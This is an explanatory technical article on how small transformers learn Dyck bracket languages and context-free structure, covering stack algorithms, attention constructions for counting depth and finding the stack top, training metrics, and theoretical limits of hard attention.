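# How transformers trained on formal languages track nested brackets and context-free structure

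## Bracket languages, grammars and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and computes a vector for each token that also depends on the tokens around it. As a language model, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The text and computer code that large language models learn from often contain clauses inside clauses and brackets inside brackets. To predict the next token, a model has to keep track of which clauses and brackets are still open. Researchers study how transformers do this by training small ones on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Most of this work concerns languages of nested brackets and the larger family of context-free languages, which also covers arithmetic expressions and much of the syntax of programming languages.

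Such languages are appealing because the right answer is available at every step. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a known algorithm solves the bracket task and that each of its variables has an exact value at every position. Researchers can compare a network's internal vectors with those values, which is much harder to do for English grammar. The comparison does not establish whether the network runs the same algorithm, since a different computation may produce equally good predictions.

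### Nested brackets and the stack

A Dyck language, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, contains the strings in which every bracket closes correctly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. The string [ ] belongs to the language, but ( [ ) ] does not, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open.

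The nesting depth at a position is the number of brackets still open after reading it:

depth = (opening brackets so far) − (closing brackets so far)

Dyck(k, D) is the language with k types of bracket and a nesting depth of at most D. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues introduced it in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020). They argued that it fits human language better than unlimited nesting does, since speakers rarely embed clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep. Ji and colleagues note that fixed-size attention networks can handle bounded nesting but not unbounded nesting.

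The standard algorithm for these languages uses a stack, a last-in, first-out memory. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top one, which must be of the same type. Here is how the stack changes over [ {, the beginning of a longer string with two brackets still to close.

| Position | Bracket read | Stack afterwards (top at right) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
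| 1 | [ | [ | 1 |
| 2 | ( | [ ( | 2 |
| 3 | ) | [ | 1 |
| 4 | { | [ { | 2 |
| 5 | ( | [ { ( | 3 |
| 6 | ) | [ { | 2 |

After position 6, the stack top (the most recent bracket still open) is the { from position 4, so the only legal closing bracket is }. A ] would be wrong because the open [ lies beneath the {. A new opening bracket is also legal, as long as the depth is below D. The shortest way to finish the string is } ].

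Tracking depth is enough to check whether brackets match when there is only one type of bracket. With two or more types, depth can't distinguish the correct string ( [ ] ) from the incorrect string ( [ ) ], because both have depths 1, 2, 1, 0. A model also has to recover the type of the most recent unclosed bracket (the top of the stack), which may be far back in the string.

For the larger languages, a network is unlikely to memorize the right response to every possible stack, though the depth limit makes this possible in principle by keeping the number of stacks finite. With 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of 5, Hewitt and colleagues counted over 34 billion possible stacks, and 20 million tokens of training data covered well under 1% of them. Their recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single memory vector forward, still closed brackets with an error below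 1 in 10,000 on strings longer than any in training, so they must have learned something more general than a table of memorized stacks.

### Grammars and parse trees

A context-free grammar (CFG) is a set of rules for rewriting single symbols. Four rules suffice for the three bracket types above, without a limit on depth:

- S → [ S ] S
- S → ( S ) S
- S → { S } S
- S → (nothing)

The grammar generates a string by starting with S and applying rules until no S remains. It is context-free because a rule can be applied to S regardless of what is to its left or right. S is a nonterminal, which means it labels a stretch of the string, or span, and does not appear in the finished string.

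A parse tree records which rule applies where. In the tree for the completed example [ ( ) { ( ) } ], the first rule applies at the root and produces the outer square brackets, an S between them and an S after them, which becomes nothing. The S between them covers ( ) { ( ) }. The second rule expands it into the first round pair, with nothing inside, and another S that covers { ( ) }. The third rule expands that S into the curly pair, and the S inside the curly pair covers the last ( ). Each nested pair of brackets thus corresponds to a branch of the tree. Grammars for human languages have many nonterminals, for noun phrases, verb phrases and so on, and often allow several trees for one string, whereas this bracket grammar allows exactly one.

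*The Algebraic Theory of Context-Free Languages* (1963), by Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, presents a theorem that any context-free language can be built from a Dyck language without a depth limit. The construction keeps only the strings that fit some regular pattern, meaning one that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, and then replaces each bracket with a fixed string of symbols, which may be empty. For example, we can start with a single bracket type, keep the strings in which all openers come before all closers, and write a for ( and b for ). The result is the language of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Roos (2025), in *Chomsky-Schützenberger Representation Theorem*, added the theorem to an online archive of computer-checked proofs.

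In a blog post, Kanazawa (2010) says the theorem follows easily from the fact that a grammar's strings are the leaves of its parse trees, read from left to right. One can write any tree as a bracket string by walking around it, opening a bracket on entering each node and closing it on leaving. The regular pattern then only has to specify which brackets may come first, which may come last and which may not be adjacent.

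The theorem is a good reason to begin with brackets, but it does not imply that a network that handles brackets can parse every context-free language. In a Dyck string, the brackets show the nesting directly. Once the replacement step has erased brackets or given several of them the same symbol, a parser has to reconstruct the nesting, and it may need a method such as dynamic programming, which stores the answers for short spans and combines them into answers for longer ones. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives a related caution that each closing bracket is determined by one matching token, which may favor mechanisms that look up a single position over those that combine information from many.

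### What a transformer computes

The transformers in all of these experiments have much the same design, which *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) describes. The network keeps one vector for each position in the string. This vector usually starts as the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for the position. Each layer reads the vectors and adds its output to them. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream, and it carries information from earlier parts of the network to later ones.

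Attention is the step that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, giving a query, a key and a value. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of t's query with the key at each position, which gives a score s for every position. A causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that the model cannot see the tokens it is supposed to predict. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

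weight on position j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₜ))

The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at t. After [ {, a head at position 6 might put a weight of 1/6 on each of the six positions, averaging over the whole string so far. It might instead put nearly all its weight on position 4, where the { stands, copying information from the top of the stack. Researchers call the second pattern stack-like attention.

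The feed-forward layer after attention is a small network that works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero (in the common ReLU version) and multiplies by a second matrix. Most of these models also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales the centered vector to a standard length, keeping only its direction. A last matrix turns the final vector into one score per token, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

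Bracket models are usually tiny by current standards. Sharma and colleagues used two layers with one attention head each. Their largest model for 20 bracket types had 64 numbers in each vector and 135,424 parameters.

### Training, and why only closing brackets count

Researchers train these models as they train ordinary language models. The model predicts the next token at each position in a string, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that follows. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over positions. The model gets no labels for depth, stacks or parse trees.

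A random procedure generates the strings. In the procedure Hewitt and colleagues used, opening and closing a bracket are equally likely whenever both are legal, and a new opener is equally likely to be of any type. Suppose the example string belongs to Dyck(3, 3). After [ { the next token is } with probability 1/2, and each of the three openers has probability 1/6. A perfect model would output exactly these probabilities, but its average loss at this position would still be about 1.24 because the next token is random.

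Accuracy over all tokens is therefore not very informative. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, this accuracy was about 25% early in a string and rose to 77% near the end, although the models closed distant brackets almost perfectly. The type of a closing bracket, however, is fully determined, so Hewitt and colleagues scored only closing brackets. They did not score whether the string may end or whether the stack is full, since a simple counter is enough to determine both. Yao, Peng and colleagues also report accuracy on closing brackets, which they call the major challenge of the language, in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021).

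Under the coin-flip procedure, most brackets close soon after they open, so a model could get a high average score while failing on the pairs that require memory. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) therefore evaluated only closing brackets at least 10 tokens away from their opener. They ranked the model's probabilities among closing brackets alone, so random guessing would score 5% with 20 bracket types. Friedman and colleagues adopted this rule, and Sharma and colleagues use the same 10-position threshold for what they call long-distance accuracy. In the completed example [ { } ], no bracket would count, since even the outer pair is fewer than 10 positions apart.

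Because the metric ranks only closing brackets against each other, a model can get full credit even where it gives most of its probability to an opening bracket, legal or not. Scoring rules also differ between papers. Wen and colleagues score any final closing bracket, whether its opener is near or far, so 97% accuracy in their work would not mean the same thing as 97% in Murty and colleagues'.

A high score on strings like those in training doesn't show what the model has learned, so most papers add harder tests. One measures length generalization, which is accuracy on strings longer than any in training. Others use deeper nesting than in training, or new arrangements of opening and closing brackets. Researchers often repeat training from several random starting points, called seeds, because two runs can end in different solutions.

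### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Probing is one of the main techniques researchers use to find out what a trained model computes. They train a probe, a simple and usually linear model, to predict a quantity such as nesting depth from the network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on new strings, the vectors contain that information, though the network may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular part of its computation, such as a head's output, one direction in the residual stream or a single attention link. The researcher removes that part and measures how much the predictions change, ideally compared with the effect of removing a random part of the same size. Sharma and colleagues cut an attention link by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions.

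Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another to find where the information that determines a prediction is located. For example, one can run the model on [ { and on [ [, whose correct closers are } and ] respectively, then copy vectors from the first run into the second, one location at a time. If copying a single vector is enough to change the second run's prediction to }, that vector already contains the information needed to choose the bracket.

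## Counting nesting depth with attention

A recurrent network can keep the nesting depth in its memory and update it after every bracket, but a transformer has no such memory, so it must compute the depth at each position afresh from the tokens so far. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, showed that a single attention head can compute the depth divided by the position.

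### Depth as a running average

In their construction, the head's key matrix contains only zeros. Every attention score is then zero, and the softmax gives each of the first t positions the same weight, 1/t. Opening brackets have the value +1 and closing brackets −1, so the head's output at position t is

(opening brackets − closing brackets) / t = depth / t

For the string ( this gives:

| Position t | Bracket | Values so far | Running average | Average × t |
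|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | ( | +1, +1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | ) | +1, +1, −1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The last column is the nesting depth.

The average is enough when there is one bracket type and no depth limit. A closing bracket is then legal whenever the depth is above zero, and the string may end whenever the depth is zero. Dividing the depth by t does not affect either test. The construction stores the average in one coordinate and its negative in another, and the feed-forward layer then sets negative entries to zero. If the second coordinate is ever positive, the string so far has more closing brackets than opening ones and is invalid.

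The average is not enough when a model needs the depth itself. In the table, the average is 1 at the first two positions, although the depth rises from 1 to 2. It stays at 1 until the first closing bracket, so a model that has only the average can't detect when it has reached a depth limit. It also can't match two positions by depth, because a depth of 1 gives an average of 1 at position 1 and 1/3 at position 3.

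### Undoing the division

Multiplying the average by t would fix this, and a position encoding could supply t, but a feed-forward layer with ReLU can't multiply two of its inputs exactly. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of techniques for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, describes how to use layer normalization to get around this limit.

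Suppose the model has 1/t as well as depth/t. Together they form the vector

(depth/t, 1/t) = (1/t) × (depth, 1)

The position affects only the length of this vector, and the depth alone sets its direction. Layer normalization discards length and keeps direction, so it cancels the division. It also subtracts the mean of the entries, so the construction includes the negative of each entry as an extra entry to make the mean zero beforehand. In a string that begins with `(()`, the depth is 1 at positions 1 and 3, and the normalized vector there is (1, 1, −1, −1). At position 2, where the depth is 2, it is about (1.26, 0.63, −1.26, −0.63).

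The model can get 1/t from a position encoding or from a start token, a special symbol placed before every string. If a head attends equally to the start token and the t brackets after it, the start token's share of the attention is 1/(t + 1), which depends only on the string's length. To read this share, the model needs a coordinate that is 1 for the start token and 0 for every bracket. A second coordinate holds the usual +1 and −1 for the brackets and 0 for the start token.

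| Position t | Start token's share | Bracket average | Bracket average ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Both quantities have the same denominator, so normalization removes it just as before.

Yao and colleagues do the whole conversion in a feed-forward layer. Its first matrix produces the scaled quantities and their negatives, normalization fixes their overall size, and the ReLU removes the negative copies. The result is a point on a circle, at a different angle for each depth. Later layers can compare two depths with a dot product, which is largest when the angles agree, and can use the angle to determine whether another opening bracket would exceed the depth limit.

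### What trained models learned

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained small transformers to see whether they would learn the averaging solution. They used the Dyck language with one bracket type and a family of languages called Shuffle-k, which have k bracket types that must each balance separately but may cross one another. The string ( [ ) ] belongs to Shuffle-2 but is not a Dyck string. A program can recognize Shuffle-k with k independent counters, and the averaging construction can recognize it with two coordinates for each bracket type.

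The models read valid strings and had to output the full set of legal next symbols at each position. A test string counted as correct only if every set was right, a much stricter measure than average accuracy on closing brackets. For Shuffle-2, the models trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and were tested on strings of up to 150. They had at most four layers and 32 numbers in each vector. Some had absolute position encodings (one for each position), some had relative encodings (based on the distance between tokens), and some had only the causal mask.

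The table gives the percentage of test strings that the models got entirely right. Each of the two longer ranges covers about 50 additional symbols.

| Language | Position information | Training lengths | Longer | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-2 | Absolute encodings | 100 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| Shuffle-2 | Relative encodings | 100 | 51.6 | 3.8 |
| Shuffle-2 | Causal mask only | 100 | 100 | 93.0 |
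| Shuffle-4 | Absolute encodings | 100 | 46.6 | 20.8 |
| Shuffle-4 | Relative encodings | 100 | 57.2 | 5.5 |
| Shuffle-4 | Causal mask only | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Shuffle-6 | Absolute encodings | 100 | 50.4 | 16.6 |
| Shuffle-6 | Relative encodings | 100 | 59.1 | 5.7 |
| Shuffle-6 | Causal mask only | 100 | 99.9 | 94.0 |

With one bracket type, the models with only a causal mask scored 100% at every length. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that explicit positional encodings hurt on longer strings because the model never saw some of those encodings in training. Each score averages the five best results from a large search over model sizes and training settings, so a typical training run may do worse.

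The researchers then examined the smallest model that generalized well on Shuffle-2 and found that its attention was nearly uniform. The value vectors of matching opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. Different coordinates of the attention output correlated with the depth-to-length ratios of the two bracket types at about 0.99. A Shuffle-4 model showed the same pattern.

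The three observations are good evidence that the attention layer computes the average, but they are not independent, because uniform attention over values of opposite sign must produce something close to depth/t. A correlation also doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on the ratio. To show that, researchers have to ablate the depth direction, as later experiments on Dyck languages did.

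The same paper reports a failure that the averaging account predicts. In Dyck(1, 2), a model must detect when a second unclosed opening bracket has reached the depth limit. Transformers with only a causal mask got 7.8% of strings right at training lengths (up to 100 symbols) and 0.4% on strings of up to 200 symbols. Position encodings raised these figures to 74.6% and 3.1%. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, scored 100% on both. The language with unlimited depth is easier for the transformer because it never has to distinguish one positive depth from another.

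The proof that a causal mask is insufficient for Dyck(1, 2) assumes there is no start token. With a start token, a run of opening brackets would give averages of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the model could distinguish them.

### Bracket languages without position encodings

Hayakawa and Sato (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, used the start token to prove a much more general result, that a transformer without position encodings can recognize and generate Dyck languages with any number of bracket types and no depth limit. To recognize a language, a network has to accept its strings and reject all others. To generate it, the network has to match the true next-token probabilities as closely as desired.

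Their generating network has three layers. In the first, the start token has an attention score of a and every bracket has a score of 0, so the start token's share is exp(a) / (exp(a) + t). Normalization turns this share into a point on a circle at an angle φ, where

tan φ = t / exp(a)

The network has thus built its own position encoding. The second layer uses the same attention pattern with values of +1 and −1, and produces an angle θ for the depth:

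tan θ = depth / exp(a)

The third layer uses both angles to find the bracket that must close next, a step the next section explains.

Recognition takes five layers. The depth after a closing bracket is one lower than the depth after its opener, so an additional layer computes depth + 1 to match them. Another layer compares each closing bracket with its opener, and the last checks that every comparison succeeded and that the final depth is zero.

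Hayakawa and Sato improve on earlier proofs mainly by reducing the width, the number of entries in each vector. They write each bracket type as a binary code of +1s and −1s, so 8 types need 3 entries and 128 types need 7. The rest of the calculation uses a fixed number of entries. Ignoring constant factors, the proofs compare as follows.

| Task | Proof | Language | Width grows as | Position encoding |
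|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Bhattamishra and colleagues | Shuffle-k | k | None |
| Recognition | Yao and colleagues | Dyck(k, D) | log k | t/n |
| Recognition | Hayakawa and Sato | Dyck, any depth | log k | None |
| Recognition | Hayakawa and Sato | Shuffle-k | log k | None |
| Generation | Wen and colleagues | Dyck(k, D) | k²D² | None |
| Generation | Yao and colleagues | Dyck, any depth | log k | t/n, t/n³ and n |
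| Generation | Hayakawa and Sato | Dyck, any depth | log k | None |
| Generation | Hayakawa and Sato | Shuffle-k | k | None |

Here n is the length of the string, or the greatest length the network has to handle. For 8 bracket types and a depth limit of 10, k²D² is 6,400, whereas the binary code takes 3 entries.

Generating Shuffle-k requires more width because any combination of the k types may be open at once, and the network has to give the right probability to every legal closing bracket. Hayakawa and Sato proved that a width growing more slowly than k / log k is too small for large enough k.

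The network can do without the start token if the first two symbols of a string differ, because it can construct a signal that marks the first position instead. If the two symbols are the same, the averages at the first two positions are identical, which is the same problem described above for Dyck(1, 2).

Hayakawa and Sato tested the theory by training models on 8 bracket types and strings of up to 700 symbols, with five seeds for each design. Models with position encodings were more accurate at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell sharply on strings of 701 to 840 symbols, while the accuracy of models without encodings fell only slightly. The start token made no noticeable difference, although Hayakawa and Sato cite earlier experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues in which it helped considerably. The results support the claim that position encodings are unnecessary, but they do not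 show whether the trained models count as the proof describes.

Some position encodings generalize to strings longer than those in training. Yao and colleagues gave their models a single number proportional to the position, kept separate from the token's vector. On Dyck(8, 10), these models stayed almost perfect on strings up to twice the longest training length, while models with learned or sine-wave encodings did not generalize.

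The proofs unusually apply normalization inside the feed-forward layer, after the first matrix has picked out the relevant entries. Standard transformers normalize the whole residual stream, so unrelated entries also affect the scaling. Hayakawa and Sato leave open whether their proof needs this arrangement. To check that it was practical, they trained language models with 124 million parameters on English text. On the WikiText-103 dataset, the model with this arrangement had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.17, compared with 19.11 and 19.44 for the two standard placements.

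### Where counting breaks down

Each token contributes less to an average as the string grows. Changing one opening bracket to a closing one lowers the depth by 2 and the average at position t by 2/t, which is 0.2 at position 10 but only 0.002 at position 1,000. Yang and colleagues describe a theorem by Michael Hahn that changing one symbol in a string of length n changes any output by at most a constant divided by n. The theorem applies when position encodings are bounded and the steps performed at each position cannot magnify small differences without limit. Under those conditions, the network produces almost the same output for a long balanced string as for the same string with one bracket flipped.

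Layer normalization can compensate for a very small signal by rescaling the vector to a standard size. In practice, the formula includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. Once the signal is small compared with that constant, normalization no longer restores it to full size, so this works only up to some input length.

Neighboring depths are also hard to tell apart. Before normalization, two adjacent depths at position t differ by 1/t. A feed-forward layer can test whether a value exceeds a threshold only if the minimum gap around the threshold is known, so a test built for strings of 100 symbols may fail at 1,000. After normalization, the gap no longer depends on length, but it shrinks as depth increases. With a = 0 in Hayakawa and Sato's formula, depths 1 and 2 are 18 degrees apart, depths 10 and 11 about half a degree, and depths 100 and 101 less than a hundredth of a degree.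 A larger a widens the gaps between high depths and narrows those between low ones.

Yao and colleagues chose their angles for a known depth limit D. The dot product of two depth vectors is 1 when the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10D²) when they differ. For D = 10, a later layer has to distinguish 1 from values that may be as high as 0.999.

Counting depth with attention takes numerical precision. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that r bits are enough for strings whose length is exponential in r, so each additional bit roughly doubles the length their construction can handle. Yao and colleagues proved that a network with hard attention, in which each head puts all its weight on one position, cannot recognize Dyck(k, 2) if its number of bits grows more slowly than log n, where n is the string length, because it has too few bits to give every position its own representation. Hayakawa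 and Sato assume unlimited precision and leave the finite case open. Practical models have a fixed number of bits, and in models trained on code, long lists can cause errors in a counting circuit.

A single averaging layer also cannot reset to zero. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested this with a language in which the symbol # cancels everything before it. With only a causal mask, one-layer models got 45.1% of strings right at training lengths, and two-layer models got 100%. In one layer, the value of # and the attention it receives can't depend on what came before it, so # cannot cancel the brackets already in the average. A second layer can use information the first gathered at #.

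### Why two bracket types need more than a count

A count is enough for one bracket type, but with two types it does not indicate which type is on top of the stack. Keeping a separate count for each type, as a Shuffle-2 model does, does not indicate this either.

The strings `( [ ( )` and `[ ( ( )` contain the same four brackets, end in the same one, and leave one round and one square bracket open. A head that averages over the whole string gives the same output for both. In Shuffle-2, either closing bracket would be legal after either string, so the counts are sufficient. In Dyck-2, the next closing bracket must be `]` after the first string and `)` after the second, so the order of the open brackets matters, and an average does not preserve it.

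Yao and colleagues credited Bhattamishra and colleagues with proving that attention with only a causal mask can solve the one-type language but not the two-type language. Hayakawa and Sato showed by construction that adding a start token and more layers is enough to solve the two-type language. Their network still counts nesting depth first, then uses it to find the opening bracket whose type it needs.

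## Finding the bracket that must close next

The nesting depth narrows the search for the stack top but does not identify it. Yao and colleagues designed two transformers by hand for Dyck(k, D). The lookup network has two layers and uses depth to find the stack top, by searching for an opening bracket at the right depth. The cancelling network has D + 1 layers and removes matched pairs from the inside out. Both designs prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

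### Looking up the stack top by depth

The stack top is the most recent opening bracket whose own depth equals the current depth. If the current depth is d, this is the bracket that last raised the depth to d. Any bracket that opened after it was nested inside it, at a depth of d + 1 or more, and has already closed.

In `[ ( ) { ( )`, the depth after position 6 is 2. The opening brackets at depth 2 are the `(` at position 2 and the `{` at position 4. The `{` is more recent, so the next closing bracket must be `}`.

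The lookup network keeps four things in the vector at each position i:

- the bracket type, as a binary code
- a bit o, which is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one
- the position i/n, where n is the length of the string
- the depth, as a point on a circle

The first layer computes the depth by averaging, as described in the previous section, and places it at the angle

θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d))

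The depth vector is u(d) = (cos θ(d), sin θ(d)). For D = 3, the angle θ(d) is 0, 14.0, 33.7 and 56.3 degrees at depths 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The second layer searches for the stack top. The query at position i contains 20D² × u(dᵢ), 1 and 2, and the key at position j contains u(dⱼ), j/n and oⱼ. Their dot product is

score(i, j) = 20D² × u(dᵢ)·u(dⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

The first term favors brackets at the current depth, the last favors opening brackets, and j/n breaks ties in favor of later positions. The dot product is 1 for equal depths and below 1 − 1/(10D²) for different ones. Because it is multiplied by 20D², a bracket at the wrong depth loses more than 2 points, which outweighs the bonus for being an opening bracket. An opening bracket at the right depth scores more than 20D² + 2, and any other bracket scores at most 20D² + 1.

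The table gives the scores at position 6 of the example, with D = 3 and a completed string of length n = 8.

| Position j | Bracket | Depth | Depth term | j/n | Opening term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` | 1 | 169.51 | 0.125 | 2 | 171.64 |
| 2 | `(` | 2 | 180 | 0.25 | 2 | 182.25 |
| 3 | `)` | 1 | 169.51 | 0.375 | 0 | 169.89 |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 180 | 0.5 | 2 | 182.50 |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | 166.15 | 0.625 | 2 | 168.78 |
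| 6 | `)` | 2 | 180 | 0.75 | 0 | 180.75 |

The `{` scores highest, but only 0.25 above the earlier `(`. An ordinary softmax over these scores would put 51% of the attention on the `{` and 40% on the `(`. The design therefore uses hard attention in this head, which puts all the weight on the highest score. A softmax can approximate hard attention if the scores are multiplied by a large enough factor. Since the tie-breaking term differs by only 1/n between neighboring positions, that factor has to grow with the length of the string. For the cancelling network, Yao and colleagues suggest one that grows slightly faster than n.

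The feed-forward layer now has the current depth and the type of bracket on top of the stack. It allows an opening bracket if the depth is below D and enough positions remain to close everything, and it allows the closing bracket that matches the top of the stack. If the head has selected the start token, which counts as an opening bracket at depth 0, the stack is empty and the string may end. The output matrix scores each closing bracket by comparing its binary code with the code of the bracket on top of the stack. The correct bracket gets one point for every digit, and each of the others gets at least one point less.

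Yao and colleagues call this generating the language, by which they mean that the network must give every legal next token a probability above some fixed threshold. This is a weaker sense than Hayakawa and Sato's, because the network need not reproduce the true probabilities. Hayakawa and Sato's third layer does the same search using the two angles from their first two layers. The depth angle picks out brackets at the right depth, and the position angle, which increases along the string, favors the latest of those brackets.

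The width of the lookup network grows only as log k, because the type code is the only part of the vector that depends on the language. A recurrent network has to store the whole stack in its memory, and Hewitt and colleagues proved that this memory must grow as D log k. For 128 types and a depth of 15, the stack takes up to 105 bits, compared with 7 for a single bracket's type. A transformer can leave the brackets where they are and retrieve the one it needs, but it needs numbers with about log n bits, and its running time grows with the square of the string length, while a recurrent network's grows linearly.

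Yao and colleagues tested the memory advantage by training two-layer transformers and one-layer LSTMs with at most 50 numbers per vector. The languages had 2 to 128 bracket types and depth limits from 3 to 15. A prediction counted as correct only if the model gave the right closing bracket over 80% of the probability it assigned to all closing brackets. The transformers scored above 99.9% at training lengths and above 94% on strings up to twice as long. The LSTMs scored below 80% on three of the languages with many bracket types and deep nesting. These results fit the theory, but accuracy alone does not show that the trained transformers look up brackets by depth.

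### Cancelling matched pairs layer by layer

The cancelling network checks whether a complete string is valid. Each position has a match bit m and an error bit e, both initially 0, along with the bracket's type, direction and position. The first D layers are identical, and each has three heads with hard attention. One head copies the position's own vector, and the other two find the nearest unmatched bracket on each side:

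left score = j/n − mⱼ, for positions j before i

right score = 1 − j/n − mⱼ, for positions j after i

Subtracting the match bit puts every matched bracket below every unmatched one, so the heads skip over pairs that have already cancelled.

The feed-forward layer then compares each opening bracket with its nearest unmatched neighbor on the right, and each closing bracket with its nearest unmatched neighbor on the left. If one opens and the other closes, the layer sets the match bit when their types agree and the error bit when they differ. If both open or both close, it leaves the bits unchanged.

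Here is what happens to the completed example, `[ ( ) { ( ) } ]`.

| After layer | Newly matched | Still unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both round pairs | `[ { } ]` |
| 2 | the curly pair | `[ ]` |
| 3 | the square pair | nothing |

In layer 2, the left head at the `}` (position 7) gives the `{` at position 4 a score of 0.5 and the outer `[` a score of 0.125. The `)` immediately before the `}` now scores −0.25 because it is already matched. The head therefore selects the `{`.

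On the unfinished string `[ ( ) { ( )`, the first layer cancels both round pairs and leaves `[ {`. This is the stack, with its top on the right, so the next closing bracket must be `}`. Cancellation therefore recovers the whole stack, not only the top that the lookup network retrieves.

Layer D + 1 gives each bracket a score of e + 1 − m. A correctly matched bracket scores 0, and any other bracket scores at least 1. If any bracket is faulty, hard attention selects a faulty one and the network rejects the string. In `( [ ) ]`, for example, the first layer compares the `[` with the `)` and sets their error bits.

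Each round removes all the innermost pairs, which reduces the string's maximum depth by one. After D rounds, a valid string with a depth of at most D has no brackets left. The number of layers therefore depends on the depth limit, not on the length of the string.

Yang and colleagues illustrate a smaller version for Dyck(1, 2) with the string `(())(()())`. Each position has an active bit instead of a match bit. The active bit starts at 1 and becomes 0 once the bracket is matched. The first layer checks only adjacent brackets and cancels three pairs, leaving `()()`. The second layer checks the nearest active brackets and cancels the remaining two pairs. The string is valid if every active bit is then 0. For k bracket types and a depth limit of D, the construction repeats the second step and also compares bracket types.

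Their formula for finding the nearest active bracket on the left appears to have a sign error. The printed score is j/n − (aⱼ − 1), where aⱼ is 1 for an active bracket and 0 for an inactive one. This scores inactive brackets higher than active ones. The score should be j/n + (aⱼ − 1), which is equivalent to the formula of Yao and colleagues.

In *An Algebra of Transformers*, Wang, Wang and Kang (2026) offer a formal verification of this depth-two network. They write the network as a chain of named operations and prove that it reads a string, outputs the final active bits and returns to waiting for input. The proof hides all the internal operations, so it would also hold for a network that computed the wrong bits. They reprint the formula with the wrong sign, although they also define the nearest active brackets correctly in words and symbols. They state without proof that the string is valid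 exactly when all the bits are 0. The argument above about removing one level per round establishes this.

Neither Yao and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report a trained model that cancels pairs layer by layer, though Yang and colleagues say that transformers learn the averaging method for one bracket type in practice. There are two reasons to doubt that the models in the experiments above used cancellation in this form. Their causal mask prevented the vector at an opening bracket from depending on later tokens, so that vector could not record that the bracket had been matched. And a two-layer model cannot cancel 15 levels of nesting at one level per layer.

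### Why unlimited nesting defeats hard attention

A string of 100 brackets can be nested 50 deep, so without a depth limit no fixed number of layers is enough for the cancelling network. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that no other method works either if every head uses hard attention. The theorem applies to any network with a fixed number of layers and heads, whatever the size of its weights or the functions it computes at each position, and it holds even with a single bracket type.

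The proof works by making a network ignore most of its input. A head with hard attention copies from only one position, so if a few symbols are fixed to receive the highest scores the head can give, it never attends to the rest. Hahn proved that fixing a small fraction of the symbols can do this for every head in the first layer at once. Each vector after that layer then depends on a limited number of input symbols, however long the string is. The first layer can therefore be treated as part of the input, and the same argument can be repeated for each remaining layer.

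90% of the symbols (or any other share below 100%) can remain free while the network's answer depends on at most c of them, where c depends on the network but not on the length of the string.

To apply this to brackets, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets. The depth reaches n/5 before the middle of the string begins, leaving room for it to rise and fall there. Even after the proof has fixed some of the middle symbols, the free ones can make the whole string either balanced or unbalanced. In a long enough string, most of the free symbols have no effect on the network's answer. Flipping one of them turns a balanced string into an unbalanced one, but the network must give the same answer to both.

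Deep nesting alone does not cause this failure. A network with hard attention can recognize the language in which some number of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets, even though its strings can be nested to any depth. The network searches for a closing bracket in the first half or an opening bracket in the second, and a single misplaced symbol proves that the string is invalid. Hahn's method works only for languages in which setting a small share of the symbols cannot determine whether a string is valid, so it does not apply here.

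A depth limit removes that condition. In Dyck(k, D), a run of D + 1 opening brackets makes a string invalid whatever the other symbols are. The strings in Hahn's proof start with n/5 opening brackets, so they all break the depth limit once n exceeds 5D. Hahn's result does not extend to Dyck(k, D), because the cancelling network recognizes that language at any length using only hard attention, provided its numbers have enough bits to distinguish the positions.

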